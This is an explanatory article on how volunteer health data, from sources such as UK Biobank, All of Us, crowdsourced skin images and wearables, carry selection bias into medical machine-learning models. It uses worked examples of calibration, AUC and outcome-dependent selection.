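# Volunteer health data for medical machine learning: representativeness and selection bias

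## From volunteered health records to a training dataset

Medical machine learning uses data about past patients to build models that make estimates about new ones, such as whether a mole is cancerous or how likely a person is to develop diabetes in the next five years. Some of the data come from hospitals treating patients. Much of the rest comes from people who chose to share it by joining a study, releasing their medical file to it, uploading a photograph or sharing readings from a watch. Patient-contributed records are health data that people choose to share for research or model training. A volunteer cohort is a group of people who chose to join a study and whom researchers then follow over time.

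People who give their data differ from people who do not, and a model's target population, the people its makers intend doctors to use it on, nearly always includes both. Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the people in the data and the target population. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, describes a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 that gathered about 250,000 answers a week on Covid-19 vaccination and overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points compared with the official benchmark. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the benchmark with only about 1,000 answers a week.

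### Four kinds of collection

UK Biobank is the best-known example of a biobank, a store of biological samples and health information that researchers can apply to use. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited people aged 40 to 69 to an assessment centre, where they answered questions, had measurements taken and gave blood. It has since followed them through their National Health Service records. According to Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, UK Biobank sent the invitations by post and chose whom to invite only by age and location. About nine million people were invited and 5.5% joined, making a cohort of over 500,000. Chiolero credits UK Biobank with major advances in medicine, epidemiology and genetics, but describes its members as healthier and better educated than the population they came from.

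The American counterpart, the All of Us Research Program, combines surveys, medical records and genomes. It began recruiting in 2018 and set out to enrol groups that earlier research had neglected. The US National Institutes of Health, which runs the programme, put enrolment at over 883,000 in June 2026, with data from 747,000 people available to researchers (NIH, 2026). These data include 747,000 sets of survey answers, 600,000 physical measurements, more than 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 electronic health records. Each type of data is counted separately, and a person may have given blood for a genome without the programme ever receiving their health record.

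Wearable devices can record health data day and night for months. All of Us accepts these data from participants who link a Fitbit they already own, an arrangement called bring-your-own-device, and it has also given some people free devices. Researchers can instead get wearable data in bulk from the manufacturer, but Chiolero points out that they then often cannot tell which population produced the data and know little about the users beyond basic demographics. Donation by the users themselves can show how the data came about, though he adds that a great many people would have to donate before the results meant much for a population.

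The fourth kind is the crowdsourced image collection. Google Research and Stanford University built the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) by placing advertisements that asked internet users for photographs of their skin problems. They received over 10,000 images, removed identifying features such as faces and tattoos, and had dermatologists label each image with a weighted list of possible diagnoses, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. *A hybrid deep learning framework for skin disease localization and classification* describes the contributors as American users of Google Search who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, symptoms and skin type. The same paper combines the SCIN images with data from wearable sensors to train a model that detects skin disease.

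### Sharing records for answers and sharing them for training

A person can also give health records to an AI company without adding to a training dataset. When someone shares a blood test with a chatbot and asks what the result means, the model uses the result as input for its answer, but its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, stay the same. In training, the developer adjusts those parameters to fit the data, so one person's record can affect the answers other people get.

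OpenAI announced a dedicated health service for ChatGPT in January 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). On 23 July it began opening the service to all logged-in adult users in the United States, who can connect their medical records and the data on their phones. The company said at the time that more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it promised not to train its foundation models (the large general models behind its products) on the connected data or the conversations that used them, whatever training setting the user had chosen.

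OpenAI has since dropped half of that promise. Under the 19 November 2026 version of its *Health Privacy Notice*, the company still does not train foundation models on the synced data. But it may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone", according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. So a synced cholesterol result stays out of training, but the conversation in which ChatGPT explains that result may be included. If a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in the chat history stays there until the user deletes the chat.

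Any training text that OpenAI gets this way comes from people who have an account, live in the United States, connected a record, talked about it and left the setting on. They are volunteers of a sort, though a fair number probably do not think they volunteered for anything.

### One person's path into the table

A team might use All of Us to build a model that predicts whether someone will develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The target population is American adults who see a family doctor and do not yet have diabetes. A 61-year-old bus driver in Ohio who belongs to this population must pass through a series of steps to end up in the training data, and he could drop out at any of them.

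The driver first has to qualify for the programme and hear about it. All of Us takes people aged 18 or over, but excludes anyone who is in prison at enrolment or lacks the capacity to consent. It recruits through health care organisations and also accepts people who come forward directly, as Kambara and colleagues describe. If the driver has no clinic, or his clinic is not a partner, he will join only if he comes across the programme on his own. UK Biobank had a related gap, because it sent no letters to 38-year-olds or to people who lived far from any assessment centre.

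An invited person then has to agree to take part. UK Biobank lost roughly 94 or 95 of every 100 invited people at this step, far more than it could lose at any later one. In All of Us, joining the programme and releasing one's medical record are separate decisions, so a person may agree to the first and refuse the second, and may withdraw later. Those who agree to take part still have to fill in the surveys and turn up to give blood and have their weight and blood pressure measured.

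The next step is record linkage, in which the programme finds the volunteer's entries in hospital and clinic databases and attaches them to his study file. Linkage fails if his provider does not share records or if his identifying details do not match. By NIH's counts, about 65% of the people in the latest All of Us release have a health record there. The figure does not distinguish among people without one because they refused, their providers sent nothing, or their records had not yet arrived. These reasons matter because a person who distrusts the programme and a person with a badly equipped clinic are likely to differ in their health too. The programme has been narrowing the gap. Its health record data grew by 22% in that release, partly because participants submitted records themselves and partly through exchanges that pass records between providers.

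A successful link may still bring in only part of the driver's history. If he visits a hospital near his sister's house in Indiana, for example, that visit may well be absent. In 2020 a task force within All of Us concluded that the records from recruiting institutions very likely missed a significant portion of participants' care. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe a follow-up collaboration with Swoop, a commercial analytics company, that used insurance data to help fill in the missing care.

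Analysts then clean the assembled data. They convert differently worded answers to one coding, remove impossible values and decide how to handle blanks. Excluding people with blanks can shrink the dataset considerably. Kambara and colleagues began with 379,454 All of Us participants who had data on at least one of ten characteristics, including education, health insurance, smoking, drinking and general health. They kept those aged 18 to 79 with data on all ten, which left 310,533, a loss of 18%. The driver would have been excluded if he had skipped the question about alcohol. Analysts can instead keep people in the dataset by filling each blank with an estimate based on the person's other answers. This technique, called imputation, involves some guesswork. The same researchers used it for the national survey with which they compared the cohort, where 21% of the values for alcohol consumption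 were missing.

The last step is to add the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. It is 1 if the driver developed diabetes within five years and 0 if he did not. If he left the programme in the third year, his five-year outcome is unknown, and the simple course is to drop him. A wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one. In most such projects, 0 means only that the record contains no diagnosis, so a man whose blood was never tested gets the same label as a man whose test was normal. If the driver had undiagnosed diabetes, he could stay in the table as a 0, and the model would learn from that error. Health records also contain nothing on people who do not obtain care. The US Census Bureau and researchers at the University of North Carolina found that this group includes people who did not seek care (more men than women), people who could not get it, such as the uninsured,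 and people healthy enough not to need it (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts*, 2026).

If he gets through all of this, his data become one row in the dataset: age 61, male, body mass index 31, systolic blood pressure 138, non-smoker, diabetes 0.

### Selection and representativeness

Statisticians describe the outcome of this whole process with a selection indicator, S, which equals 1 if a person is in the data and 0 if not. A person's chance of having S = 1 is the product of the chances at the separate steps. With the vertical bar read as "given", and some of the steps merged to keep it short:

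P(S = 1) = P(invitation) × P(consent | invitation) × P(linkage | consent) × P(complete row | linkage)

Because the chances multiply, moderate differences at each step add up to a large one. Suppose one invited person has an 8% chance of consenting, then a 90% chance of having their records linked successfully and a 90% chance of remaining in the data after cleaning and labelling. For a second invited person, the figures are 4%, 70% and 70%. The first has about a 6.5% chance of ending up in the table and the second about 2.0%, so a twofold difference in consent becomes a more than threefold difference in inclusion. The value of S also depends on the table, so the driver may have S = 1 for a model that uses only survey answers and S = 0 for one that needs a genome.

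Representativeness concerns whether the people with S = 1 are good enough stand-ins for the target population. Epidemiologists usually call a study representative if it uses a random sample of that population. Chiolero argues that such a sample is neither necessary nor sufficient for the findings to apply to the target population, and that researchers should ask how far a given finding applies to a target population they have named in advance. For model building, it helps to define representativeness as how closely a dataset matches a named target population on the characteristics that matter for a named use.

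Under this definition, whether a dataset is representative depends on its intended use. About 22% of the SCIN images show skin infections, while only 1.35% show malignant or premalignant growths. That may accurately reflect what worries people enough to search for it online, which would suit a tool that helps them make sense of a rash at home. A clinic that sees patients referred for suspected melanoma has a very different mix of conditions. NIH reports that 86% of participants in the latest All of Us release belong to groups underrepresented in biomedical research, a category in which it includes women and older adults. Kambara and colleagues found that the cohort differed from the US population on all ten characteristics they compared. Having extra members of a small minority group helps when training a model to work well for that group, but anyone estimating the national rate of diabetes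 has to correct for them.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Chiolero writes that representativeness is usually considered important for describing a population, such as estimating how common a disease is, and much less important for finding out whether one thing causes another. He considers even that contrast debatable. Prediction seems closer to description. A model that gives the driver a 12% risk of diabetes estimates how often people like him get it, and if people like him in the data got it less often than those outside, the 12% is too low.

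### Ranking people and getting their risks right

Selection affects two common measures of a model's performance, AUC and calibration, in different ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk will go on to have the outcome.

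A model can have a good AUC but poor calibration. Suppose developers trained one on volunteers who fell ill half as often as otherwise similar people in the target population. Doctors then use it to sort 1,000 people from that population into three groups.

| Group | People | Predicted risk | Actual rate | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 2% | 4% | 10 | 20 |
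| Middle | 300 | 10% | 20% | 30 | 60 |
| High | 200 | 30% | 60% | 60 | 120 |

Of the 1,000 people, 200 fall ill and 800 do not, which makes 160,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill person has the higher predicted risk in 132,000 of these pairs, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is 0.825, which most researchers would call good. But the model predicted only 100 cases, half the actual number. Doubling every prediction would make the calibration perfect and leave the AUC unchanged, because the groups would stay in the same order. Conversely, a model that gave everyone a risk of 20% would predict the correct total but have an AUC of 0.5.

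Which failure does more harm depends on how doctors use the model's output. If they have room for 200 people on a prevention course and take those at the top of the list, they need only the ranking, and this model works well. If they offer a drug to everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 15%, they will miss the entire middle group, whose real risk is 20% and who account for 60 of the 200 cases.

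## Who joins, who shares records and who keeps contributing

UK Biobank kept a little information about the people it invited who did not join, so they can be compared with those who did. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using the invitation list of 9,238,453 people. For most of them, the list gave sex, month of birth, location and the Townsend index, a score of how deprived a neighbourhood is. The share of invited people who joined was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. About 9% of people aged 60 or over joined, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. Women joined somewhat more often than men (6.4% against 5.1%).

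Fry and colleagues had no data on characteristics such as smoking for the people who did not take part, so they compared participants with the general population instead, using the census and the Health Survey for England. The survey interviews a random sample of the population each year and adjusts its results for people who do not respond.

| Characteristic | Group | UK Biobank | General population |
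|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes now | Men 45–54 | 15% | 22% |
| Smokes now | Women 45–54 | 11% | 20% |
| Obese | Men 45–54 | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Obese | Women 45–54 | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Reports diabetes | Men 45–54 | 4.5% | 8.1% |
| Reports cardiovascular disease | Men 45–54 | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Owns home outright | Both sexes, 50–64 | 56.7% | 40.6% |

At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among UK Biobank volunteers was 46.2% below the national rate in men and 55.5% below it in women. This is healthy volunteer bias, the form of selection bias in which participants are healthier than the people they are meant to represent. *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population* reports a smaller difference in cancer rates, about 10% overall.

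The gap for cardiovascular disease is probably overstated, because most of it comes from abnormal heart rhythms (1.5% against 5.7% in men aged 45 to 54). The figures for angina and heart attacks are much closer, at 2.8% and 3.6%. Fry and colleagues warn that the two studies worded some questions differently and asked them in different ways. The volunteers also did not look healthier on every measure. Among male smokers aged 45 to 54, those in UK Biobank were more likely to smoke at least 20 cigarettes a day (46% against 41%). Prostate cancer was more common in the cohort than in the country, perhaps because health-conscious men ask for the blood test that detects it.

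*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* compares the cohort with census records of people who had been eligible to join. In the census, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% in UK Biobank. Because the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average, these figures understate how much healthier they were than eligible people of the same age.

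### Joining a biobank as a patient

UK Biobank recruited by writing to people at home. A biobank that recruits patients when they come for care can instead skew toward people in worse health. Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, studied ATLAS, the biobank of the health system at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Patients must opt in. Recruiters began in surgical and blood-testing settings and later sent messages through the online patient portal. By the end of 2023, 104,516 people had consented, or 6.7% of the 1,568,927 adult patients in the comparison.

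The people who opted in differed socially from other patients in much the same way as UK Biobank's members differ from the British public. They were more often White (57.3% against 43%), less often on state insurance (2.1% against 4.0%) and less likely to smoke (4.0% against 6.4%). But they visited on 12.8 days a year, compared with 6.7 for patients who had not enrolled, and had more diagnoses of nearly every kind.

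The enrolled patients were not necessarily sicker. A patient who visits twice as often gives doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. Also, 70.2% of enrolled patients had their family doctor at UCLA, against 21.8% of the others, whose diagnoses may well be recorded at another clinic. When Pimplaskar and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart, it reached an AUC of 0.85, but the figure fell to 0.69 among patients who all had their family doctor at UCLA. Much of the difference between the groups is therefore whether UCLA is their usual clinic, though clearly not all of it.

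Not everyone who consented to join ATLAS has genetic data. ATLAS takes its genetic samples from material left over after later clinical visits, so members who do not return supply none. At the time of the analysis, 54,770 members, a little over half, had usable genetic data.

### Living long enough to be invited

Volunteer studies cannot include people who died before recruitment. UK Biobank, which began recruiting in 2006, could enrol a man who had survived a heart attack but not his neighbour, born in 1942, who had died of one at 58.

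Deaths before recruitment change the mix of illness in a cohort. Suppose a disease has an aggressive form and a slow form, and 100 people aged 50 develop each. Over the next ten years, 80 people with the aggressive form die, as do 10 with the slow form. A study that recruits at age 60 can find only 20 people with the aggressive form and 90 with the slow form. The aggressive form has fallen from half of all cases to 18%, even if every survivor agrees to take part.

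Researchers can reduce the problem by studying only cases that appear after people enrol. *Review of Mendelian randomization studies on common male-specific diseases*, which covers genetic research into causes of disease, recommends this for prostate cancer because slow-growing tumours may be overrepresented among men who already have the diagnosis when they join. In *Limited overlap between genetic effects on disease susceptibility and disease survival*, researchers ran a check of this kind by repeating their analyses on people who had enrolled before their disease began.

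Whether it matters that the data exclude people who died before UK Biobank or All of Us could recruit them depends on the target population. The diabetes model in the earlier example would serve living adults without the disease, a population that does not include them. The exclusion matters more for a model that predicts survival after a new diagnosis. If its developers trained it on people who were diagnosed before they joined, the training data included hardly anyone who died soon after diagnosis, and the model will probably overestimate new patients' survival.

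Selection happens again at each later visit. *Genetic influence on within-person longitudinal change in anthropometric traits* reports that UK Biobank members with repeat measurements had a death rate about 70% lower than that of members measured only once. Some of this difference arises because people who died before the second visit could not attend it.

### Agreeing to share medical records

Agreement to release medical records varies widely between studies. *A systematic literature review of attitudes towards secondary use and sharing* found rates from 41% to 96.3%. *Analysis of four studies in a comparative framework*, which covered British surveys, found higher consent in studies that focused more on health, but the characteristics associated with consent differed from study to study.

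The direction of the skew in who agrees to share records is hard to guess. Knies, Burton and Sala (2012), in *Consenting to health record linkage*, examined consent in a long-running British household survey that was not mainly about health. They found no bias by socio-economic position or state of health. Men and people aged 16 to 24 were more likely to agree to linkage, and people who had recently seen a family doctor were less likely to. A developer who used only the linked records would therefore have too few people with recent entries in their records.

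Most of the people whose health records are missing from All of Us seem to have agreed to share them. In *Long-Term Engagement of Diverse Study Cohorts in Decentralized Research*, Yadav, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2025) analysed the programme's September 2021 data and found that 94.6% of participants had agreed to share their health records. More than a third of the people in the programme's recent releases have no health record there, although the two figures come from different years.

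The way records are collected also affects who is represented. Most All of Us records come directly from health care organisations, but participants can also send theirs by connecting a patient portal. Zeng, Waxse and Denny (2026), in *Robust replication of associations across patient-mediated and provider-sourced EHR data*, compared 19,703 people who had used a portal with 373,887 whose providers had sent the data. The portal group was 75.8% White and 4.5% Black, and the provider group was 52.2% White and 17.7% Black. More of the portal group had a college degree (58.9% against 43.1%), and their records covered a longer period (a median of 12.8 years against 9.8). The portal group currently makes up only 5% of the total, but if the programme fills its gaps mainly through portals, it will get longer histories from a whiter and better-educated group.

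### Having a scan

In 2014 UK Biobank began inviting members to have magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, heart and abdomen. Lyall, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*, compared the 47,920 people scanned by January 2021 with the roughly 450,000 others. They used self-reports and staff measurements from when members joined, about nine years before the typical scan.

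For measurements such as blood pressure, Lyall and colleagues report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The scanned members lived in less deprived areas (0.21), were younger (0.19) and had a lower body mass index (0.18) and systolic blood pressure (0.14). They also scored higher (0.36) on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, which only about a third of the cohort took when they joined. That difference is larger than the one for deprivation, which the abstract calls the largest effect.

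For yes-or-no characteristics, the paper gives another measure, Cramér's V, on which 0.1 counts as small. V stays low when a condition is uncommon, even if one group has much more of it than the other. Every value in the paper is below 0.1. The value for diabetes is only 0.037, although in the same results the odds of diabetes among scanned members are about half those among the rest.

Lyall and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Stents and pacemakers can rule out a scan, illness makes the journey harder, and some of the less healthy members had died before scanning began. Of these, they could directly count only the 1,069 people who came to a centre but were not scanned because staff judged it unsafe.

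Joining and scanning together remove far more people with diabetes than either does alone. Among men aged 45 to 54, diabetes affects 8.1% of the general population and 4.5% of UK Biobank. For that to happen, a man with diabetes must have been about 0.53 times as likely to join as a man without it. Members with diabetes were then roughly half as likely to have a scan:

0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 0.27

Of 1,000 men in the population, 81 have diabetes and 919 do not. Multiplying the 81 by 0.27 gives about 22, which is 2.3% of the new total of 941 (22 + 919). Diabetes would therefore be a little over a quarter as common among the scanned men as in the country. This estimate is rough because the national survey asked only 391 men of that age about diabetes, and the halving at the second step is an average over both sexes and all ages.

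The scanned members also showed weaker links between illness and mental performance. The standardised coefficient linking diabetes to lower reasoning scores was −0.054 among people without a scan and −0.019, about a third as large, among those with one. For high blood pressure, the coefficients were −0.052 and −0.028. The link between diabetes and slower reactions was half as strong in the scanned group. On a memory test, the results for diabetes and heart disease did not clearly differ between the groups. All these effects are small, but a researcher who had data only from the scanned members would conclude that diabetes matters less for reasoning than it does in the rest of the cohort.

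Fry and colleagues judge UK Biobank unsuitable for estimating how common diseases are, but say that its links between risk factors and disease can hold more widely because it contains large numbers of people at different levels of risk. The imaging results show that a further round of volunteering can change such a link, even with nearly 48,000 people left. They do not refute Fry and colleagues, since they compare two parts of UK Biobank with each other and not with the public.

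### Answering more surveys and linking a Fitbit

All of Us enrolled a cohort that was less White than the US population. Yadav and colleagues studied who responded when the programme then asked participants for more data. The table gives each group's share of those who completed enrolment, of those who answered an optional survey about access to health care, and of those who linked a Fitbit they already owned.

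| Group | Enrolled (329,038) | Optional survey (124,528) | Own Fitbit (11,615) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Black | 21.0% | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.4% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 42.3% | 30.6% | 21.8% |
| Female | 60.7% | 65.4% | 70.6% |

About 53% of White participants had answered the optional survey, compared with about 16% of Black participants. Part of that gap may be due to delay. Among those who completed the optional surveys, White participants took a median of 115 days after enrolling and Black participants took 202, so any dataset that closes on a fixed date will miss more responses from Black participants.

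For Fitbits, the rates were 5.5% among the 177,637 White participants and 0.8% among the 69,084 Black participants. Yadav and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, but chance could not plausibly produce such a gap between groups this large. Their test may have compared the percentages without accounting for sample size.

A later analysis covers more people but addresses a slightly different question, which is how many participants have any Fitbit record. Carrier and Navalta (2026), in *Demographic and Socioeconomic Factors Associated with Fitbit Ownership*, found such records for 52,860 of 633,547 participants, or 8.3%. The rate was 11.2% among Asian participants, 10.3% among White participants and 4.1% among Black participants. These figures include people to whom the programme had given a device, so they do not measure ownership in the usual sense, despite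 the paper's title.

The mix of participants who had their own Fitbit and participants who were given one may explain Carrier and Navalta's oddest result. After they adjusted for other neighbourhood features, people in richer areas were less likely to have a Fitbit record, whereas consumer surveys usually find that wearables are more common among people with higher incomes. Carrier and Navalta suspect that the free devices went disproportionately to poorer participants, and add that richer people may prefer other brands, such as the Apple Watch. They knew of no marker in the data that would separate the two groups. Fulda, Waxse and colleagues (2026), in *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, did separate them in the same data release, for participants who also had health records. Of those with their own device, 83% were White, compared with 59%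 of those with a supplied one.

### Wearing the device and staying in the study

A linked watch collects little useful data if it is rarely worn, so researchers set a minimum amount of data and drop everyone who falls short. *Characterization of Post-Viral Infection Behaviors Among Patients With Long COVID* (Zhang, Sharp and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that gave Fitbits to 172 patients of a San Diego clinic network that mostly serves people on low incomes. Nearly all the patients had long COVID, and a few had chronic fatigue syndrome. To be included, a patient had to wear the device for at least 20 hours a day on at least seven days. Only 82 patients did so, although the study period lasted up to a year.

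The 82 patients who gave enough data were less likely than those who did not to be Hispanic (37% against 55%) or to prefer Spanish (43% against 63%). Of the 92 patients who preferred Spanish, 35 (38%) gave enough data, compared with 59% of the others. The patients who gave enough data were also four and a half years younger on average, but their symptoms at the start were no different. Everyone had received the same free device, so the cost of buying one cannot account for the gap.

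Studies that run entirely through a phone app can lose people within days. Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, pooled eight American studies from 2014 to 2019, with 109,914 participants. Across the studies, participants stayed for a median of 5.5 days. The median was 7 days for people aged 60 or over and 2 or 3 days for those under 50. Hispanic, Asian and Black participants made up larger shares of the groups that used the apps least. In two studies, patients referred by their clinician stayed for a median of 44 days, against 4 for patients who had found the study themselves. Participants stayed longest in the one study that paid them, for a median of 26 days, though that study also differed from the others in other ways.

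Newer studies have retained participants much better. In *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) collected data from iPhones and Apple Watches for a year. They screened 17,150 people, of whom 5,684 were eligible and consented, 4,542 completed the first assessment and 3,333 stayed to the end. Those who stayed were 73% of the people who completed the first assessment, but 19% of those screened. The researchers selected participants to fill quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and severity of depression, so the early losses do not show who would have volunteered without quotas. The later losses are more informative. Completion rose with age, from 65.3% among people aged 18 to 25 to 90.2% among those over 65. It fell with depression, from 79.9% among people with few or no symptoms at screening to 61.6% among the most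 severely depressed.

Illness seems to keep some volunteers contributing and make others stop. In the studies that Pratap and colleagues pooled, people who had the condition under study stayed for a median of 13 days and people without it for 6, presumably because those with the condition had more reason to care about the results. But among people who all have some stake in the subject, severe symptoms can make the tasks harder to keep up. *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, which covers 614 people in a depression study that lasted up to two years, found the most severe depression among those who took part least. The training data for a model that recognises depression from watch readings could therefore include plenty of people with moderate symptoms but too few with severe ones.

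Differences in completion can still have only a small effect on the final mix of participants. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, people with severe depression made up 6.7% of those who began and 5.6% of those who finished, so an 18-point difference in completion changed the group's share by about one percentage point over one year.

Drop-out also depends on what the study asks for. In the two-year depression study, 45% of the people who stopped answering surveys after eight weeks went on sharing Fitbit data, for an average of 42 weeks. Their later records include activity and sleep but not the survey answers that would label them as depressed or well, so developers can use those records only if they don't need the labels.

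Requiring long records can also undo recruitment efforts. In the data that Fulda and colleagues used, 79% of people with their own Fitbit had at least a year of readings, compared with 19% of those with a supplied one. If a developer kept only people with a full year, the own-device group would grow from 46% of the data to 78%. Fulda and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the later start of the supplied-device programme. Few of its participants had been in it long enough to have a full year of data.

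Studies have recorded people's reasons for stopping more often than their reasons for never joining. Patients in the long COVID study cited forgetfulness, rashes and difficulty with the technology. *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions*, a review of digital programmes for people with fatty liver disease, found that illness, work and family duties were the usual reasons in the studies that recorded them, and that loss of interest was less common. Several of those studies could not reach participants who had left.

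People who never joined are even harder to survey. UK Biobank's invitation list shows that people in deprived areas were less likely to join, but not whether they lacked time, distrusted the project or felt too ill to travel. Evidence on internet access has a similar gap. According to *Technology Access, Digital Literacy, and Enrollment Support Preferences*, 66 of 605 people who joined All of Us through a community clinic had no internet access. This shows that people can join without it, but the study included only people who had joined, so it cannot show how many others did not join because they lacked it.

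## How selective participation changes what a model learns

The accuracy of a model trained on volunteer data depends on why people joined and which characteristics the model uses as inputs. The model can estimate risk correctly for everyone even if the volunteers differ sharply from the target population, or be badly wrong even for groups that joined in large numbers.

Let X stand for the inputs, such as age and smoking, and let Y equal 1 for a person who falls ill and 0 for one who does not. As before, S equals 1 for people in the data. A doctor needs P(Y | X), the risk among everyone in the target population with inputs X. The training data contain only people with S = 1, so the model learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the risk among volunteers with those inputs. Bayes' rule connects the two:

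P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, X) / P(S = 1 | X)

The fraction at the end is the chance of joining among people who fall ill, divided by the average chance among everyone with the same inputs. If it equals 1, the two risks are the same. Selection is therefore harmless when, among people with the same inputs, those who fall ill are as likely to join as those who stay well. It doesn't matter whether 1% or 90% of them join, as long as some do.

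A small example shows what happens when this condition holds and when it fails. A target population has 200,000 people, half in group A and half in group B. Over five years, 10% of A and 20% of B fall ill, so the average risk is 15%.

### A different mix with the same risks

Suppose groups A and B each have 100,000 people, and 10% of A and 2.5% of B join a cohort, regardless of whether they will fall ill. The cohort then has 10,000 people from A and 2,500 from B, so B makes up 20% of it instead of half. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs differs between the training data and the target population but the risk for given inputs is the same. Among the volunteers, 1,000 people from A (10%) and 500 from B (20%) fall ill. A model that has group as an input learns both risks correctly.

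A model without group as an input can learn only a single figure for everyone, 12% (1,500 out of 12,500). That is 2 percentage points too high for A, 8 too low for B and 3 too low on average. A model trained on a random sample would also give everyone the same figure, but that figure would be 15%. So the same cohort can be harmful for one model but not another. If developers drop an input such as neighbourhood, perhaps because clinics do not record it, they may introduce a selection error that the fuller model did not have.

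*Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) sets out the general rule that selection depending only on a model's own inputs, however strong, leaves the risk for given inputs unchanged. A difference in inputs between volunteers and other people therefore shows that selection took place, but not that the model's risk estimates are wrong. For example, UK Biobank's shortage of people from deprived areas need not distort a model that has deprivation as an input.

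Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, nonetheless count selection on the inputs as a form of bias. They have a point, because Delord's rule concerns the true risks among volunteers, and a model may be too simple to fit them. Suppose the risk is 5% at age 50, 10% at 60 and 25% at 70, and a developer fits a straight line to volunteers of whom 45% are 50, 45% are 60 and 10% are 70. The line predicts a risk of about 20% at age 70, compared with 23% if there were equal numbers at each age. Neither line matches the true risks, but the line fitted to the volunteers has its largest error at 70, the age with the fewest volunteers.

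### When people who fall ill join less often

Now suppose people in group B who will stay healthy join at a rate of 3%, and those who will fall ill join at 1.5%. Of the 80,000 who stay healthy, 2,400 join, and of the 20,000 who fall ill, 300 do. The risk among B's volunteers is 300 out of 2,700, or 11.1%, while the true risk in the group is 20%. Including group as an input no longer helps, because the model learns a risk of 10% for A and 11.1% for B and misses most of the difference between them.

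This is outcome-dependent selection, in which participation depends on the outcome even among people with the same recorded characteristics. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, give a formula for its effect on logistic regression, a common type of risk model. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

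log-odds among volunteers = true log-odds + log r(X)

Here r(X) is the rate at which people with inputs X who fall ill join, divided by the rate at which people with the same inputs who do not fall ill join. In group B, r is 0.5. The true odds of illness are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the odds among volunteers are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which is a risk of 11.1%.

Kundu and colleagues show that if r is the same for everyone, only the model's intercept changes, the constant it adds to every person's log-odds. Suppose that in both groups, 10% of people who stay healthy join and 5% of those who fall ill do. The model then learns risks of 5.3% for A and 11.1% for B. Both are far too low, but the odds in B are still 2.25 times those in A, as in the population, so one correction to the intercept would fix both. When r differs between groups, as in the example where it is 0.5 in B and 1 in A, the model learns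 the wrong effect of group, and correcting the intercept can't fix that.

When people join a cohort while healthy, a later illness cannot have affected their decision to join, so any link between the two must come from something already present, such as early symptoms or poverty. After people join, outcomes can still affect whose data reaches the training set, as when severely depressed participants leave a phone study before it records the outcome. When a model diagnoses an existing disease, the disease itself can affect who contributes data. For example, a person may photograph a mole because it has started to bleed.

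### Selection on something the dataset does not record

Tiredness could produce the joining rates in group B. Suppose 80% of the people in B who will fall ill are often tired, compared with 20% of the rest, and that 1% of tired people and 3.5% of others join, whatever their future health. The joining rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3.5% = 1.5% among people who will fall ill and 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3.5% = 3% among the rest. If the dataset does not record tiredness, the developer again gets 11.1%.

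If the dataset records tiredness, the model can use it as an input and the error goes away. Tired people in B have a 50% risk and the others have a 5.9% risk, both in the population and among the volunteers. Including tiredness turns outcome-dependent selection into covariate shift. Measuring the right extra characteristic can therefore improve a model more than recruiting many more people.

The remedy works only if the doctors who use the model can also supply the extra input. If they cannot, a developer might fill in the missing values with estimates based on the volunteers. But only 12% of the volunteers in B are tired, compared with 32% of everyone in B, so filling in values at the volunteers' rate brings the average prediction back to 11.1%. Delord proves that, in general, filling in values this way reproduces the simpler model's error in full.

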